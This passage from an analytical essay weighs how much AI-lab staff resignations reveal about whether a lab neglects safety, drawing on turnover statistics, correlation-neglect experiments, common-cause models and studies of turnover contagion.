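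DeepMind's recent losses show that many prominent people can leave a lab for other reasons. In June 2026, within a day of each other, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues followed him. In August, Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left to start a company. Five current and former employees told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, shares in companies that were about to go public, poor morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Others disliked the shift from open-ended research to products.

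Nolan also reported "heavy losses" from the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its 2021 paper had 29 authors, and 13 of them have left. At the 12% a year implied by SignalFire's figures, a group of 29 would lose about 13 people in five years. The AlphaFold authors were not recent hires, so the rate may not fit them exactly. Still, the total is what ordinary turnover would produce, even if several people left close together.

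Independent departures at the usual rate, however, are a poor explanation for OpenAI's losses in 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 of some 30 AGI safety staff had left by August, though the count is uncertain. At OpenAI's general departure rate of 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, and the Poisson probability of losing 14 or more is about 1 in 700. Even across five such teams over three years, the probability of finding a loss that large would be only about 2%. Neglect is one possible explanation, but a shared event could also have raised everyone's chance of leaving.

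### The 70% of safety staff who had gone

In May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, a blogger tried to measure how much of its safety leadership had gone by asking three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced) to rank current and former employees by their importance to AGI safety. On average, more than 70% of the people on each list had left, including everyone in the top five of every list. The blogger concluded that this was far beyond coincidence.

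For comparison, a reader then asked GPT-4o the same question about "AGI capabilities" or "AGI advancement" instead of safety, and 60% of the people on the resulting list had left. The reader still found the events at OpenAI alarming, but warned that it is easy to exaggerate by giving a number with nothing to compare it to.

If 60% is a fair estimate of how many leading people leave for reasons unrelated to safety, those reasons could account for most of the original figure. The likelihood ratio for each exit would be 70/60, or about 1.2, far below the 3 in the earlier example. On a list of ten names, 70% and 60% differ by one person.

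Both figures are weak, though, because chatbots supplied the names. A chatbot tends to list people who appear often in its training text, and leaving OpenAI can make someone appear more often, especially if they went on to found a rival. This would inflate both percentages. The safety lists also included people such as Schulman and Alec Radford, who were still at OpenAI and whose main work was not obviously safety. The blogger at first counted Brundage among the departed five months before he left, and later corrected the post. The 70% is also an average over three chatbots, while the 60% comes from one.

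Both figures also count everyone who had ever left, including the founders of Anthropic, who had left more than three years earlier. With steady turnover of 15% a year, 62% of any group will have left after six years and 73% after eight. OpenAI was eight years old at the time, so ordinary turnover could have produced either number. A useful test would list safety and capabilities staff at a fixed date, using the names on papers published in 2022, for example, and count how many in each group had left by a later date.

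### How coverage makes a wave

Reporters have many exits to choose from. A lab with 2,000 employees and 15% annual turnover loses about six people a week, and most of these departures never make the news. After a famous resignation, editors take more interest in the next few, so some that would have gone unreported get an article. Reported exits can then rise sharply even if the actual number of exits stays the same.

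An article can also present unrelated exits as a single story. Writing about the February 2026 exits, Tech Brew counted at least four top figures "loud quitting" within a week and treated their number as a sign of a larger ethical problem. But two of the four were the xAI co-founders, whose farewells were friendly and gave no ethical reason.

The same Tech Brew article included Ryan Beiermeister's firing, which was reported in February but had happened about five weeks earlier, in early January. It also included the closure of OpenAI's seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was wrapping up and stayed at OpenAI with a new title. A reader who counts everything in the article will overestimate how many people left that week.

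Repetition has a similar effect. OpenAI's firing of three researchers was in the news both before and after Robinson's essay in October 2026, so someone skimming the headlines could easily have counted seven exits instead of four. Even a reader who counts correctly may feel surer that OpenAI mistreated the three after reading five articles about it, although the articles drew on the same few statements by OpenAI and the researchers.

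### Do people notice when reports share a source?

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it with a guessing game. Subjects estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average but noisy.

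The control group saw the four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate directly, but got the rest through three intermediaries, each reporting the average of A's estimate and one other computer's. Enke and Zimmermann compare A to a press agency that sells its reports to several newspapers, each of which also has its own source.

In one round, the control group saw the computers' estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers was the average of computer A's 12 and another computer's estimate. Subjects knew this, so they could recover the original estimates (a report of 10.5 meant the other estimate was 9) and also reach 7.75. Someone who simply averaged the four reports would get 9.88, because A's high estimate is in all of them. The median answer was 8 in the control group and 9.2 in the second group. The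 true number was 10, so the mistake brought people closer to the truth in that round. Correlation neglect gives too much weight to the shared source, which can reduce the error when that source is accurate.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject on a scale from 0 (fully corrected for the shared source) to 1 (did not correct for it at all). They then varied the task.

| Version of the task | Median neglect, reports with a shared source | Median neglect, independent reports |
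| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Stakes raised by 200% | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Simpler task | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Each of these groups had 47 subjects. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, so the subjects were probably not just saving effort. In the simpler task the typical subject made no mistake, although individual scores varied even more than in the baseline. The medians also don't show how much subjects differed from one another. When Enke and Zimmermann sorted the 94 subjects who saw correlated reports in the first two versions into two types, about 17% corrected for the correlation almost perfectly, and the other 83% had an average neglect of 0.79.

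The subjects could do the arithmetic. Another group got a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do, and its median neglect was only 0.09. When intermediaries multiplied each estimate by 1.5 instead of mixing in A's, people corrected for it without help. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), the published version of the study, concluded that people have trouble noticing the double counting and thinking it through. By analogy, readers may be good at allowing for a newspaper's known bias against OpenAI and still fail to notice that five newspapers are repeating one report. The problem may well be worse outside the laboratory, because news articles rarely show who got what information from whom. In a separate test in the 2013 paper, subjects read real newspaper articles and estimated Germany's economic growth from two related forecasts, and they again showed significant neglect.

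Experts make the mistake too. The statistician Andrew Gelman admitted that he and a colleague had ignored the correlation between early-voting tallies when updating a forecast of the 2016 US presidential election. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) begins with this example, but the experiment it reports gave a more complicated result. In each round, 172 subjects saw ten forecasts of a fictitious company's earnings, some from group A and some from group B, and then made their own prediction. The errors in the A forecasts were usually independent. In most versions of the experiment, the errors in the B forecasts shared a component, and the subjects knew how large it was.

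Hossain and Okui could then compare the weight that people put on each group's average with the best possible weight. A single B forecast was more accurate than a single A forecast, with an error variance (the average squared error) of 265 against 500. If B's errors were independent, averaging five forecasts would reduce the variance to 53. But when 250 of the 265 was common to all of them, averaging five reduced it only to 253, so the five together were hardly better than one. These are the weights on group B when each group supplied five forecasts:

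| Correlation within group B | Best weight | Weight subjects chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Weak | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The subjects gave strongly correlated forecasts far too much weight, as Enke and Zimmermann would predict, but gave weakly correlated forecasts too little. Hossain and Okui attribute this to two mistakes. The subjects neglected correlation almost completely, and they also thought all the forecasts were more precise than they were, roughly as if they had taken the square root of each variance. Variances of 500 and 265 then look like 22 and 16, which hides much of group B's real advantage. When the correlation was weak, this second mistake outweighed the first. This explains the low weight better than overcorrection for a weak correlation does, because the subjects also gave group B too little weight when its forecasts were fully independent.

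Nobody has run these experiments with news of resignations, where people are also unsure how closely the events are linked. If people treat resignations as Hossain and Okui's subjects treated forecasts, they will give five resignations about the same weight whether one dispute caused them all or the five people barely knew each other. That would be far too much weight in the first case and could be too little in the second.

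## What if one event set off all the exits?

Chance is a poor explanation for OpenAI's departures in 2024, but a single event that unsettled the whole safety staff could explain them. A simple model shows how much outsiders could learn from the departures in that case.

Suppose a lab employs six safety researchers and may have a crisis this year, such as a fight over who runs the company. The probability of a crisis is 0.6 if the lab neglects safety and 0.2 if it doesn't. After a crisis, each researcher leaves with probability 0.4, whether or not the lab neglects safety. Without a crisis, nobody leaves.

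The probability that all six leave is then 0.6 × 0.4^6 if the lab neglects safety and 0.2 × 0.4^6 if it doesn't. The 0.4^6 cancels, which leaves a likelihood ratio of 3. The same happens with any other number of exits, because the crisis is the only thing in the model that depends on the hypothesis. Six exits therefore raise the probability of neglect from 20% to 43%, the same as one exit does.

Researchers also leave real labs in years without a crisis. If each researcher has a 5% chance of leaving when there is no crisis, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 for one exit, 2.3 for two and 2.9 for three. A single exit now counts slightly against neglect, since a crisis would probably have driven out more than one person. Later exits only make an outsider surer that there was a crisis, so the ratio approaches 3 but never exceeds it.

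A common cause means the resignations are not independent, even if we know the lab is negligent. In the version where nobody leaves without a crisis, a researcher at a negligent lab has a 24% chance of leaving (0.6 × 0.4). If a colleague has left, there must have been a crisis, so the chance rises to 40%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general pattern in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains that a common cause makes each of two events more probable. It also "screens off" one event from the other, meaning that they are uncorrelated once we know whether the cause occurred.

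If the crisis that set off the exits was front-page news, the exits add no further evidence about the hypothesis. An outsider has already multiplied the odds by 3 because of the crisis. Researchers are equally likely to leave after a crisis at both kinds of lab, so each exit that follows has a likelihood ratio of 1. Multiplying by 3 again for the exits would count the crisis twice.

### What insiders know beyond the event

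Now change one assumption. After the crisis, each researcher leaves with a probability of 0.5 if the lab neglects safety and 0.2 if it doesn't, perhaps because people who have watched safety work go short of resources have less reason to stay. Everyone knows about the crisis, so the probability of neglect already stands at 43%. If four of the six leave, the likelihood ratio for those decisions is

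(0.5^4 × 0.5^2) / (0.2^4 × 0.8^2) = 0.015625 / 0.001024 ≈ 15

The squared terms are for the two who stayed. The probability of neglect rises to 92%.

| Researchers who leave, out of six | Likelihood ratio | Probability of neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 15 | 92% |
| 5 | 61 | 98% |
| 6 | 244 | 99% |

If only one person leaves, the probability of neglect falls to 15%, which is lower than before the crisis. Five people went through the same upheaval and stayed, which would have been less likely at a negligent lab.

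In both versions one event sets off all the exits, and they come equally close together, so an outsider can't tell the versions apart by the common trigger or the timing. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the insiders reacted only to the public event or also to what they privately knew about the lab. The second calculation assumes that the researchers decide separately after the crisis, so it overstates the evidence if they influence one another.

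### Why people with old doubts might leave at the same time

Insiders might have private doubts for months and then all act within the same few weeks. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, offer a three-stage explanation for this kind of pattern. At first, people follow their routines, so nobody can see what the others privately know. Then some people's private information passes a threshold and they change their behaviour, which reveals some of that information. Finally, everyone else reacts to the change. Caplin and Leahy apply the model to industrial investment and outline how it could apply to bank runs and political upheavals.

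In the investment version, which Cunningham (2004) describes in *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning*, many firms are building plants without knowing whether demand will be high or low. Each period, every firm gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right more often than not. Continuing costs money, but so does restarting a suspended project, so a firm with a few bad signals keeps building and waits to see what others do. While all the firms continue, none can tell how many have had bad signals.

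The most pessimistic firms, which have had only bad signals, stop first. The others count how many have stopped. If many have, they conclude that demand is low and all stop in the next period. If only a few have, they carry on, and the firms that stopped pay to start again.

Suppose that each of 30 researchers at a lab sees one sign a month of how it treats safety, and resigns after six worrying signs in a row. At a negligent lab 60% of the signs are worrying, and at a careful lab 40% are. The chance that a researcher's first six signs are all worrying is 4.7% at the negligent lab and 0.4% at the careful one. Nobody resigns in the first five months. In the sixth, the probability that at least two people resign is 41% at the negligent lab and 0.7% at the careful one, so two or more resignations that month are about 60 times as likely at the negligent lab.

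This is the best case for treating a sudden wave as strong evidence. Each early leaver's decision rests on six months of observations, so each resignation has a likelihood ratio of about 11 (1.5 to the sixth power), compared with 1.5 for a single month's sign.

It depends on several conditions, however. The researchers must have seen different things. If all 30 formed their doubts from one leaked memo, their exits reflect only one observation. Researchers on one team also talk to each other, unlike the firms in the model, and may have pooled their doubts long before anyone left. Something must have kept them from leaving sooner, such as unvested shares, which they would lose by leaving early, or the hope of changing the lab from inside. Their doubts must also concern safety, because people can pass a threshold of frustration with a lab's products or its chief executive in the same way.

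The early leavers must also have acted before they could react to each other. In the basic model, everyone learns the answer from the size of the first group, so the mass exit that follows adds nothing for an outsider who counted that group. The largest part of a wave may therefore be the least informative. This resembles the information cascades reviewed in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), except that Caplin and Leahy let people choose when to act.

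Cunningham tested the theory on 258 semiconductor plants that firms were building or upgrading between 1995 and 2002. Firms suspended or cancelled 39 of these projects, in two clusters. Among plants installing a major new technology, a 1% rise in the number of other suspensions made a suspension 3.6% more likely, as Caplin and Leahy would predict. Among plants using conventional technology, suspensions elsewhere made a suspension less likely. Cunningham suggests that these firms were in a war of attrition, where each gains if its rivals give up first. Resignations from a lab could similarly make the remaining safety researchers less likely to leave, since they may become more influential, or feel more needed, when colleagues go.

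The plants could also have stopped at the same time because they all faced the same slump. Cunningham tried to remove this effect by controlling for sales growth and for conditions in each region and year. An outsider watching one lab has no comparable data.

A sudden wave of resignations can also lead people to act on private information that has nothing to do with the lab. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models people who delay abandoning failing projects because quitting would make them look less able. When a shock forces some capable people to quit, others with poor projects quit at the same time to "blend in with the crowd". With parameters that Grenadier and his coauthors consider reasonable, a shock that ends 1% of projects leads people to abandon 10% of them. Similarly, a researcher whose work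 was going badly might wait to leave until a wave of principled resignations, and might do so as readily at a careful lab as at a negligent one.

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, found a more informative kind of clustering in a model of company news. Bad market news can lead firms to release their own bad news immediately, so negative announcements cluster. Firms in such models can disclose only the truth, whereas Grenadier and colleagues' quitters can hide why they are leaving. A researcher who resigns and publishes a specific, checkable complaint is more like the firms.

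### How often does an event start the decision to quit?

For decades the standard account of quitting was that people become dissatisfied, look for something better and leave when they find it. In 1994 Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell, two professors at the University of Washington, proposed the "unfolding model", in which most routes out of a job begin with a "shock", a jarring event that makes someone start to think about leaving. University of Washington Magazine's *2 UW professors changed the way we look at workplace turnover* describes four paths:

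- Someone has planned to leave once an event occurs, such as admission to graduate school.
- Something abhorrent happens, such as a boss pressing an employee to break the law, and the person leaves abruptly.
- An event such as an approach from another employer makes someone compare jobs and realise that they are dissatisfied.
- Dissatisfaction grows without any shock.

A researcher who stays until some shares vest is on the first path. A broken promise about safety could put someone on the second or third path, and a rival's offer could put someone on the third.

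Holtom and Inderrieden (2006), in *Integrating the Unfolding Model and Job Embeddedness Model*, looked for shocks in a survey of people who had registered for the US business school entrance test. Of the 819 who had left their employers voluntarily, 58% described a shock. In earlier tests by Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 61% of 33 nurses and 70% of 212 accountants did so. Of the shocks that Holtom and Inderrieden found, 76% were positive, 16% were negative and 80% were expected. But these figures depend partly on how four judges coded the answers. The judges treated a job offer as expected unless the person had called it unsolicited, and as positive by default because the person had left.

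The survey could not show how many of the people who stayed had also experienced shocks, so we can't tell from it how much a shock raises the chance of quitting. *Mapping the decision to quit* (Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues, 2006) cites a study of 84 American accountants in which shocks played a part more often in decisions to leave than in decisions to stay, but that study's response rate was only 14%.

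Morrell and colleagues also tested the model on 352 nurses who had left jobs in Britain's National Health Service. About 44% reported a particular event that had made them think of leaving. But 23% of the nurses fitted none of the model's paths, compared with 7% of the accountants in Lee and Mitchell's own test. Morrell and colleagues also objected that the definition of a shock depends partly on its effect. If an event counts as a shock only when it makes someone consider quitting, finding shocks behind so many resignations is unsurprising.

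These results make a trigger plausible for any one exit, but they don't show that colleagues usually share the same trigger. Many shocks affect only one person, such as a spouse's new job or a quarrel with a manager. In *Collective Turnover Response Over Time to a Unit-Level Shock*, Pieper, Maltarich and colleagues (2022) studied a shock that affects a whole workplace, the departure of its general manager. They tracked voluntary exits after 239 general managers left a large American retailer between 2012 and 2014, and found a period of abnormal quitting that could begin after a delay. Exits that start some months after an event may therefore be a response to it.

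The event that triggers a resignation also doesn't have to be where the decision began. Kulik, Treuren and Bordia used exit interviews to sort leavers into the model's paths and found that some dissatisfied employees had experienced "final straws", events that confirmed an earlier thought of leaving. Others needed a combination of shocks, such as a problem at work and an offer from elsewhere. Final straws fit Caplin and Leahy's account well, because the person had already gathered reasons to leave.

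### Triggers that have nothing to do with safety

Some events that trigger resignations are more likely at a lab that neglects safety, such as a broken promise to safety staff, the closure of their team or a struggle for control of the company. Others, such as vesting dates, share sales, mergers and a rival's hiring round, happen at careful and negligent labs alike.

Lee and Mitchell found that the date of a bonus was clearly triggering exits at a bank that was losing many new employees after a few months. The employees had planned to complete a three-month training programme, collect a $2,000 bonus and quit. On Lee and Mitchell's advice, the bank began withholding the bonus until people had worked there for a year.

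A calendar trigger has a likelihood ratio of about 1, but the exits that follow it may still be informative. If shares vest in March at every lab, the date explains why people leave in April, but not why four of six leave at one lab and one of six at another. The best comparison is with the same lab's earlier vesting dates. If two people usually leave after a vesting date and eight leave this year, the calendar explains only two of the eight exits.

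An outsider can check for each kind of trigger by looking at who left, when, and where they went.

| Possible trigger | Pattern to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Vesting date, bonus or share sale | People from many teams leave just after the payment, as they did after earlier ones |
| Merger or reorganisation | Lawyers, finance staff and engineers leave along with safety researchers |
| A rival's hiring round | Several people join the same employer, perhaps the same team |
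| Broken safety promise or dissolved safety team | Safety staff leave much faster than others, and some had objected earlier |

The Thinking Machines exits fit the third row closely. xAI's exits in February 2026 came just after its merger with SpaceX, but Nolan reported that the company had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering over the previous year. That suggests a company-wide cause that predates the merger. The planned stock market listing is a less obvious trigger, because employees usually have a reason to stay until they can sell their shares. However, those whose shares have already vested may lose little by leaving early.

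What people give up by leaving can rule out some calendar triggers, such as vesting dates. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any shares vested, whereas someone prompted by a vesting date would leave after it. The Straits Times' report on the resignation, *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), noted that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks. A change like that could set off a wave of resignations, but no one is known to have left with Coxon, whose stated complaint was about the race between labs.

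Anthropic's other employees were not necessarily content, since Hubinger and Marks endorsed much of Coxon's warning and stayed. If people who share a leaver's view often stay, few exits are only weak evidence that a lab is careful.

Dates can also rule out a supposed trigger. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Sutskever and Leike had left, so the dissolution cannot have caused their exits, though it may have contributed to other exits that summer. Exits in the same week, such as Hitzig's and Sharma's, may also have had different triggers.

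### The November 2023 crisis as a trigger

OpenAI's board crisis is the best candidate for a shared trigger in any of the waves. Three of the seven people on the May 2024 list have a documented connection to it. The seven left between about three and six months after the crisis, which is consistent with the delay that Pieper and colleagues describe.

The crisis was public, so an outsider should have updated on it in November 2023, though how far is debatable. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it but gave no examples, and a board can lose trust in a chief executive even if the company handles safety well. Because the announcement was vague, insiders may also have known much more than outsiders about what had happened.

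Some evidence suggests that the later exits drew on older information. Kokotajlo had thought about leaving before the crisis, and Leike described a long disagreement that reached a breaking point. For both, the final events seem to have added to existing concerns rather than created them. But other safety staff may have left because they had been on the losing side of the crisis. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, most of the company had demanded Altman's return, and a team whose leader has just lost such a fight may expect poor prospects even at a careful lab.

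The strength of this evidence depends on how many staff would have left a careful lab after the same crisis. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Suppose half would leave after such a crisis if OpenAI neglected safety, but only 20% would leave a careful lab. Each exit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in favor of neglect, and each decision to stay has one of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 14 exits and 16 decisions to stay have a combined ratio of 2.5^14 × 0.625^16, or about 200. If 40% would have left a careful lab, the combined ratio is about 1.2.

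Nobody knows the true percentage. OpenAI's staff as a whole went through the same crisis and, according to the best available figures, left at a rate of roughly 18% a year. That rate is only weak support for the lower number, because most of the staff had wanted Altman back and he returned. A better comparison would be with employees outside the safety teams who had refused to sign the letter demanding his return, but no one has published how many of them left.

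## Do friendships and colleagues' exits make people quit?

People on a safety team watch each other, and one resignation may be part of the reason for the next. The figures for OpenAI's 14 exits don't account for this, because they count each exit as a separate decision made after the boardroom crisis. Researchers call the effect turnover contagion, and it can begin while a colleague is still preparing to leave. In 1986 the organisational researchers Krackhardt and Porter wrote that "turnover itself causes more turnover", and described exits that snowball through a workplace's communication network. *The turnover contagion process* (Porter and Rigby, 2021) reviewed 42 papers and found that researchers used different names, theories and methods for contagion and had no clear definition of it.

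Exits can also cluster in a network without one causing another. *Predicting employee turnover from communication networks* compared three models: people leave because those they talk to directly have left, because they occupy a similar position in the network to others who leave, or because they are at its edge. Only the first clearly involves influence, because people in similar positions may have similar working lives and people at the edge may have little reason to stay.

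### How one exit could lead to another

*Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) argues that colleagues' exits influence people mainly through comparison. Changing jobs is risky, so people look at what others like them are doing, and a colleague who is going to interviews makes leaving seem more realistic. If this is right, people should react most to leavers who resemble them. *Who Is Leaving and Why?* (Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson, 2023) found that pattern at a large retailer, where strong performers followed other strong performers out and weak performers followed weak ones. According to Advisory Board's *When an employee leaves, will others follow?* (2023), a summary of press coverage of the study, weak performers did not follow strong ones.

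If people mostly copy colleagues like themselves, one of the checks for a trigger becomes harder to interpret. Safety staff might leave much faster than everyone else because the lab broke a safety promise, or because one safety researcher resigned for personal reasons and similar colleagues followed.

A leaver can also alert colleagues to jobs elsewhere. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, used monthly records of employees at Danish companies from 2008 to 2016 to study whether people changed jobs more often when firms that had hired their former colleagues expanded. Ten extra new positions at those firms raised a person's chance of changing jobs that month by 15%, from about 1% to 1.15%. Nearly all the extra moves were to firms where the person had a former colleague. Safety researchers at a frontier lab have little need for a friend to tell them that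 rivals are hiring, so news of jobs probably matters less there.

Recruitment probably matters more. Someone who leaves may ask former colleagues to follow, and they may have good reason to, even if they are content where they are. *Hiring molecules, not atoms*, a study of private-sector workers in Denmark, found that people who changed employers together earned 5.5% more than people who moved separately. Anthropic's founding and OpenAI's rehiring of three people from Thinking Machines both look like joint moves. It makes little sense to treat each exit in such a move as separate evidence, because the group made something close to a single decision.

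Someone may also leave because they have lost a friend, or a manager who defended the team's budget. Losing like-minded colleagues can have the same effect even if they weren't close friends. Fietz and Schmeißer (2024), in *Racial Peer Effects at Work*, studied small groups of Brazilian workers after one member died unexpectedly. Non-white workers were 1.1 percentage points less likely to stay at the firm over the next three years if the colleague who died was non-white rather than white. White workers' retention did not depend on the colleague's race. The effect was smaller among people who had worked with the deceased for longer, so grief for a friend is a poor explanation. Fietz and Schmeißer think non-white workers preferred colleagues like themselves. A researcher left among people who don't share their worries about AI might quit for a similar reason, whether or not the lab is negligent.

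When colleagues leave, those who remain may have more work to do, or be unable to do their own work properly. *Staff Engagement, Coworkers' Complementarity and Employee Retention* (Moscelli, Sayli and Mello, 2022) analysed ten years of payroll records from England's public hospitals. Senior doctors were more likely to stay where nurses stayed. Where nurses' retention was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), doctors' retention tended to be higher by 11% of a standard deviation. Nurses' retention did not depend on doctors' in the same way. Doctors rely on nurses to care for patients, and a safety researcher may rely just as much on the engineers who run the experiments.

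Finally, an exit can weaken the taboo around leaving. Felps and colleagues ran 11 focus groups at a leisure company and a bank, and noticed that people could talk about leaving much more freely at sites where many had already left. This may make later exits more informative. If a researcher has serious doubts about a lab's safety work but has stayed out of loyalty, a colleague's resignation may free the researcher to act on those doubts. The second exit then depends on the first but still reflects what the second person knows.

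### How large is the effect?

Felps and colleagues also surveyed employees at both companies, then tracked who quit. They had usable answers from 8,663 people in 1,037 departments of the leisure company, which ran golf courses, clubs and resorts, and from 234 people in 45 branches of the bank. Their main measure was "job embeddedness", which covers how well people fit their job and community, how many ties they have there and how much they would give up by leaving.

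People with more embedded colleagues were much less likely to quit, even after allowing for their own embeddedness, satisfaction and commitment. When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of quitting was 8.5% rather than 15.4% at the leisure company, and 4.2% rather than 12.9% at the bank. Felps and colleagues also asked about job hunting at the bank, and found that people whose colleagues did one standard deviation less of it had a 35% lower chance of quitting.

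These are large differences, but they don't measure the effect of an exit. Felps and colleagues measured how settled people's coworkers were and, at the bank, whether those coworkers were looking for other jobs, but they did not test what happened after one of them left. They also had no data on what people saw or heard their coworkers do, or on the quality of leadership. A bad branch manager could have made the whole staff look for other jobs without anyone copying a coworker.

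Sajjadiani and colleagues studied exits using 22 months of records from 1,620 shops. UBC, where Sajjadiani works, puts the number of employees at roughly a million in its article *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*. On average, 0.23 further resignations followed each resignation, 0.17 each dismissal and 2.2 each layoff. If contagion fully explains the first figure, 100 resignations lead to 23 more, and follow-on exits make up a little under a fifth of the total.

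Employees' reactions to a dismissal depended on who was dismissed. According to Advisory Board, after the retailer dismissed a weak performer for cause, the quit rate fell from 1.5% to 1.43% among strong performers and rose from 2.01% to 2.24% among weak ones. But UBC warns that if a company dismisses a strong performer without a clear justification, other strong performers start to leave. If the same is true at OpenAI, the effect of firing three safety researchers in 2026 will depend on whether their colleagues believed the company's account or the researchers' account.

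Chhinzer and Oh (2021), in *Is quitting contagious?*, found a similar difference among 201 salespeople at 93 car dealerships, who became more inclined to leave after a strong performer quit and less inclined after a weak one did. A supportive, inspiring manager reduced the effect of losing a strong performer. This study is weaker evidence than the retail study because it measured intentions to leave rather than actual exits and had only about two salespeople per dealership.

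In *Is contagious turnover overrated?*, Stehlík (2026) compared the effects of managers and peers in more than 2.7 million monthly employee records. The table shows how much a person's risk of quitting rose after someone else announced a resignation.

| Months since the announcement | Direct manager resigned | One peer resigned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 107% higher | 41% higher |
| 3–4 | 56% higher | 12% higher |
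| 5–6 | 55% higher | Negligible difference |

At first, a peer's resignation had less effect in a larger team, whereas a manager's had the same effect in teams of all sizes. But Stehlík warns that the analysis can't separate contagion from a bad environment that drives out both the manager and the team. A study could address this by looking only at exits unrelated to the workplace, such as retirement or a partner's relocation. If colleagues still quit more often afterwards, contagion would be a better explanation.

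*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) compared roughly 34,000 small German firms where an employee had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. The dead employees' colleagues were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to stay, and their pay rose by about 0.6% in the following year. Jäger and Heining's explanation is that firms paid more to keep the people they had because outsiders were hard to find and train.

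So losing a colleague does not usually start a chain of departures by itself, at least where the employer can respond with higher pay. If resignations do spread, it is probably because they have effects that deaths do not. A resignation can make colleagues think less of their employer or more of the jobs available elsewhere, and the person who left can recruit them. Chhinzer and Oh likewise expect no contagion when a strong performer leaves to study or retire early, because leaving for those reasons does not suggest trouble at the company.

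### Why friends may leave together without influence

Most studies of contagion have to deal with homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends or colleagues. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other. They may also have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because a shared love of thrills brought them together on roller coasters. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in November 1940, when jumping was the safer choice.

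The similarity that led people to become friends can be hard to see. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who became friends because both had recently been injured. The injuries also changed their weight. Someone who knew about the friendship but not the injuries could easily conclude that one student's weight had influenced the other's.

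Now suppose that Ana and Ben are friends on the same safety team. Ana decides in January whether to leave, and Ben decides in June. An outsider has records of thousands of similar pairs, which show this:

| | Ben leaves | Ben stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana leaves | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| Ana stays | 16.5% | 58.5% |

Ben leaves in 34% of the cases where Ana has left and in 22% of the cases where she has stayed. Ana's decision may be influencing Ben's. Perhaps everyone has much the same character, Ana has a 25% chance of leaving, and her leaving raises Ben's chance from 22% to 34%.

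But homophily can produce the same table. Suppose that in half of the pairs both friends are restless, and each has a 40% chance of leaving. In the other half both are settled, and each has a 10% chance. Neither friend's decision affects the other's. Both leave in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 8.5% of pairs, and the other three figures match as well.

If the lab had persuaded Ana to stay, Ben's chance of leaving would have fallen from 34% to 22% under the influence explanation, but stayed at 34% under homophily. The records can't show which explanation is right, even if they cover millions of pairs.

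Shalizi and Thomas prove that the problem is general. Ana's exit is evidence about her character. Because she and Ben are friends, her character is evidence about his, which affects whether he leaves. Ana's exit therefore predicts Ben's even if he never hears about it. Knowing who left first doesn't remove the link. Controlling for known traits helps only if they capture all of the hidden traits' effect on either quitting or who befriends whom. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics, and point out that some of what it attributed to contagion could still be due to unmeasured traits.

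In 1993, the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, the reflection problem, which arises when researchers try to work out how much a group's average behaviour affects its members. Suppose 20% of a team leaves in a year. Each person may have had a 20% chance of leaving, regardless of what the others did. Or each may have had a 10% chance for reasons of their own, plus half of the team's overall exit rate. Since 10% + 0.5 × 20% is also 20%, the team's exit rate fits both accounts. Comparing teams doesn't solve the problem unless we know how many people would have left each team without their colleagues' influence. According to Shalizi and Thomas, Manski showed that researchers can't generally measure the group's effect without strong assumptions, and sometimes can't even with them.

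People can also mistake contagion for the effect of a shared trait. In Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people who only imitated their friends came to make choices that matched their lasting traits, although the traits had no effect on the choices. Suppose most of the people in a wave of exits had attended the same training programme. Perhaps the first leaver happened to have attended it, and many friends from there followed. The wave would then not be evidence that the programme produces people who are quick to quit.

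### Do findings from shops and banks apply to AI labs?

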